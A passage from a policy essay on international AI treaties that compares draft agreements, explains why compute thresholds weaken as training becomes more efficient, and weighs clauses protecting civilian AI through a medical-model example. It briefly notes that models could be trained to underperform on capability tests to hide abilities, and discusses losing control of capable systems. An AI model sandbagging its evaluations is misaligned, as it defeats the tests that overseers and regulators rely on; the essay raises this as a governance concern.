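| MIRI draft, 2025 | All parties, including the United States and China | No training above 10^24 FLOP, and approval needed from 10^22 | Training below 10^22, and running existing models | When the United States and China agree |
| Secure Chips Agreement, 2024 | States that want the best chips | Safeguards on frontier training | Training that meets the safeguards, and ordinary computing | When a state complies |
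| Finke's recommendation, 2026 | China and NATO members | A cap on training compute | Training below the cap | After five years, unless the parties extend it |
| Amodei's principles, 2026 | Companies, under national law | Safety tests, and a wait before AI helps to build AI | Development that passes the tests | After 60 to 90 days, for the wait |
| Altman and Brockman's principles, 2026 | Companies that agree | A ceiling on capability relative to people | Progress up to the next ceiling | When developers demonstrate safeguards |

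### Why compute thresholds age

Treaty drafters favor compute as a basis for limits because an inspector can estimate it before a training run starts. Belfield and MIRI would both prefer to regulate a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those in advance, and a dangerous model may already exist by the time developers discover what it can do.

A fixed compute limit permits more capable models each year because, as Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. MIRI uses an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1, which took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in January 2025, would fit under the 10^24 ban after about fifteen months. After five and a half years it would fit under 10^22, and anyone with sixteen H100s could train it in 18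 days without telling an inspector.

The trend is an average, and a single invention can bring faster progress. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Epoch AI also finds that the best scores on its capabilities index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the turn to reinforcement learning.

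MIRI would ban research into better training methods and lower the thresholds if progress continued anyway. At the average rate of progress, the Council would have to divide both thresholds by three every year to hold capability constant. After five years, the ban would start at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than parties could originally use without asking. The free allowance would be about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in less than two hours.

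A capability limit would not weaken over time in this way. Finke suggests forbidding AI that can copy itself without human help, carry out cyberattacks above a certain level, or do a large share of today's intellectual work. Developers could then train models of any size, as long as the models stayed within the limit. But governments would need tests that developers could not cheat, and Finke accepts that nobody has written them. A state could also train its model to do badly on the tests to hide an ability.

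### Three clauses and a medical model

Suppose a middle-income country wants to train its own medical model on its hospitals' records and scans and on medical writing in its own languages. It plans to use 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 used. A thousand H100s, which would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, could do this in about three months. The run would be three times the limit in the MIRI draft, so the country would have to ask for an exception, which either the United States or China could veto. A clause protecting civilian AI might give the country a firmer claim to train the model.

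**Freedom below a threshold.** *Every party may train AI models with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. The Council may lower this figure only for all parties alike, and must publish its reasons.*

This would not allow the planned model, which is 300 times too large, but the country could make a useful substitute if somebody had already released a good general model for others to adapt. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each fragment of text. With 10^22 operations, the country could further train an existing model of 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion fragments of medical text. That is a large amount of text, but the resulting model would keep the weaknesses of the original.

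The numerical limit determines whether a run is lawful, so nobody would have to judge the country's intentions. But the limit would have to keep falling to remain effective. A party might then argue, as Iran does about enrichment, that others were taking away something the treaty had promised. The second sentence of the clause anticipates that complaint, but does so by making explicit that every party's freedom may shrink almost to nothing.

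**Freedom for peaceful purposes.** *Nothing in this agreement shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right of all parties to develop AI for peaceful purposes.*

The medical model would pass easily, whether it used 3 × 10^24 FLOP or a thousand times that. So would almost everything the leading companies do. Amodei writes that he went into AI because he expected it to become the most effective way to speed up medical research, and that its power for good and ill comes from the same source, "much like the human mind itself". If he is right, the most capable general model may also be the best medical model, and a clause that protects medicine would also protect the development of frontier models.

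In the nuclear case, "peaceful" works as a limit because a government has to divert uranium reactor fuel and enrich it further to make a weapon, and inspectors have some chance of noticing. The word would work the same way for AI if the only danger were that governments might turn civilian models into weapons.

MIRI worries instead that people may lose control of a very capable system whatever they built it for, so the danger does not depend on anyone diverting it from a peaceful use. A hospital's good intentions would not make the model safer, just as a mining company's would not make a nuclear explosive safer. The MIRI draft therefore ignores purpose, as the NPT does for nuclear explosives. It defines superintelligence by what it could do, and treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to create it.

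To make the word "peaceful" workable, a drafter might borrow from the Biological Weapons Convention, which allows biological agents only in types and quantities that a peaceful purpose justifies. The agency would then have to decide how large a model medicine needs. A vaccine laboratory's needs can be sensibly limited because extra anthrax does not improve its tests. But a larger medical model often makes better diagnoses, so developers could always justify a slightly larger one.

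**Access in return for restraint.** *A party that keeps the limits may use approved models for health, science and education, at cost and on the same terms as any other party. Only an independent panel may suspend this access, after finding that the party has broken the agreement.*

The country would give up training its own large model and get to use somebody else's, which may well be better than any it could have built. This is the only one of the three clauses that entitles a country to be supplied with access to a model. It would also reverse the rule in the MIRI draft that a model's owner decides who may use it. Since companies own most of these models, their governments would have to buy licences or pass laws to keep the promise.

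The nearest precedent in the NPT is Article V, which promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. That promise was never fulfilled, partly because the technology never became practical. Useful AI models already exist, so a promise to share their benefits would be much easier to keep.

A guarantee of access to AI models would share some weaknesses with the guarantees that suppliers have offered to states that forgo enrichment. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers could cut a country off or read its patients' records. To prevent this, the agency could place copies of approved models in data centres in several countries. Unlike reactor fuel, a model is not used up when it runs. It would also become outdated slowly under a general halt, since nobody would be training a better one.

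However, the agency would have to approve uses as well as models, so "approved" would mean more than it did when MIRI wrote its draft. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Amodei now wants a legally required wait before a new model helps build the next one, which suggests that running a model can be as sensitive as training one. A ministry of health would therefore have to accept some monitoring of its queries.

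### Whether an agreement should include such a clause

MIRI expects the United States and China to bring in nearly all other states through their influence, with sanctions if necessary. On that view, those states could be offered a clause protecting peaceful AI development, but it would not be needed to get them to join. Belfield's analysis of the supply chain supports this view, since only a few companies in a handful of countries can make the best chips, which gives them tighter control over supply than nuclear suppliers ever had.

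Other governments matter more to the draft's inspection scheme than this implies. MIRI considers data centres with 10,000 H100s fairly easy to find, partly because their buildings and power lines show up in satellite images. It is unsure about those with 1,000, and thinks that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. For small clusters, inspectors would depend on each country's police, tax offices and sales records. Threats can get a government to sign a treaty, but they are less likely to get it to search its own warehouses thoroughly. As software improves and smaller clusters become dangerous, the agreement would depend more and more on states that had no part in writing it.

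A clause that gave those states something of value would help. It would also make the agreement more legitimate, because a rule that the two leading countries can change at will looks like a way to protect their lead, even if they sincerely fear the technology. West Germany and Japan asked for assurances about civilian industry before they accepted the NPT, and a similar request would be reasonable here.

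The argument against a right to train AI up to a set limit is that exercising it would lawfully bring a state close to being able to exceed the limit. A state that had lawfully gathered a thousand H100s for its hospitals would already have the engineers, data and electricity it needed, and could expel the inspectors and train past the 10^24 FLOP ban in a month. Similarly, enriching uranium to reactor grade completes most of the work of making bomb material.

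An inalienable right to civilian AI would also make enforcement harder to defend. Under the MIRI draft, a party that withdraws has to give up its chips. If the treaty included such a right, that party would say that the chips were its own and the demand was illegal. If other states bombed a government's data centre, that government would cite the right as Iran cites Article IV.

How strong these objections are depends on what the parties share. Chips are useful to a country but also bring it closer to the limit, much as an enrichment plant does. Access to a model over the internet gives a country better medicine but almost no ability to train a rival model. The agency Belfield proposes would promote access and benefit-sharing, and MIRI suggests that countries might pool resources so that fewer of them need their own programmes. Neither specifies how much a state would get or what it could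 do if the benefits stopped.

Drafters who want both participation and a firm limit would therefore do best to combine the first clause, which allows small models, with the third, which guarantees access. The allowance would exempt ordinary research from inspection, and guaranteed access would compensate states as the allowance shrank. Some governments would still refuse because they want the ability to build AI more than its benefits, whether for defence, for prestige or because they do not trust the supplier. Offers of nuclear fuel did not satisfy such governments either, and an AI agreement would have to rely on inspection and chip controls to restrain them.
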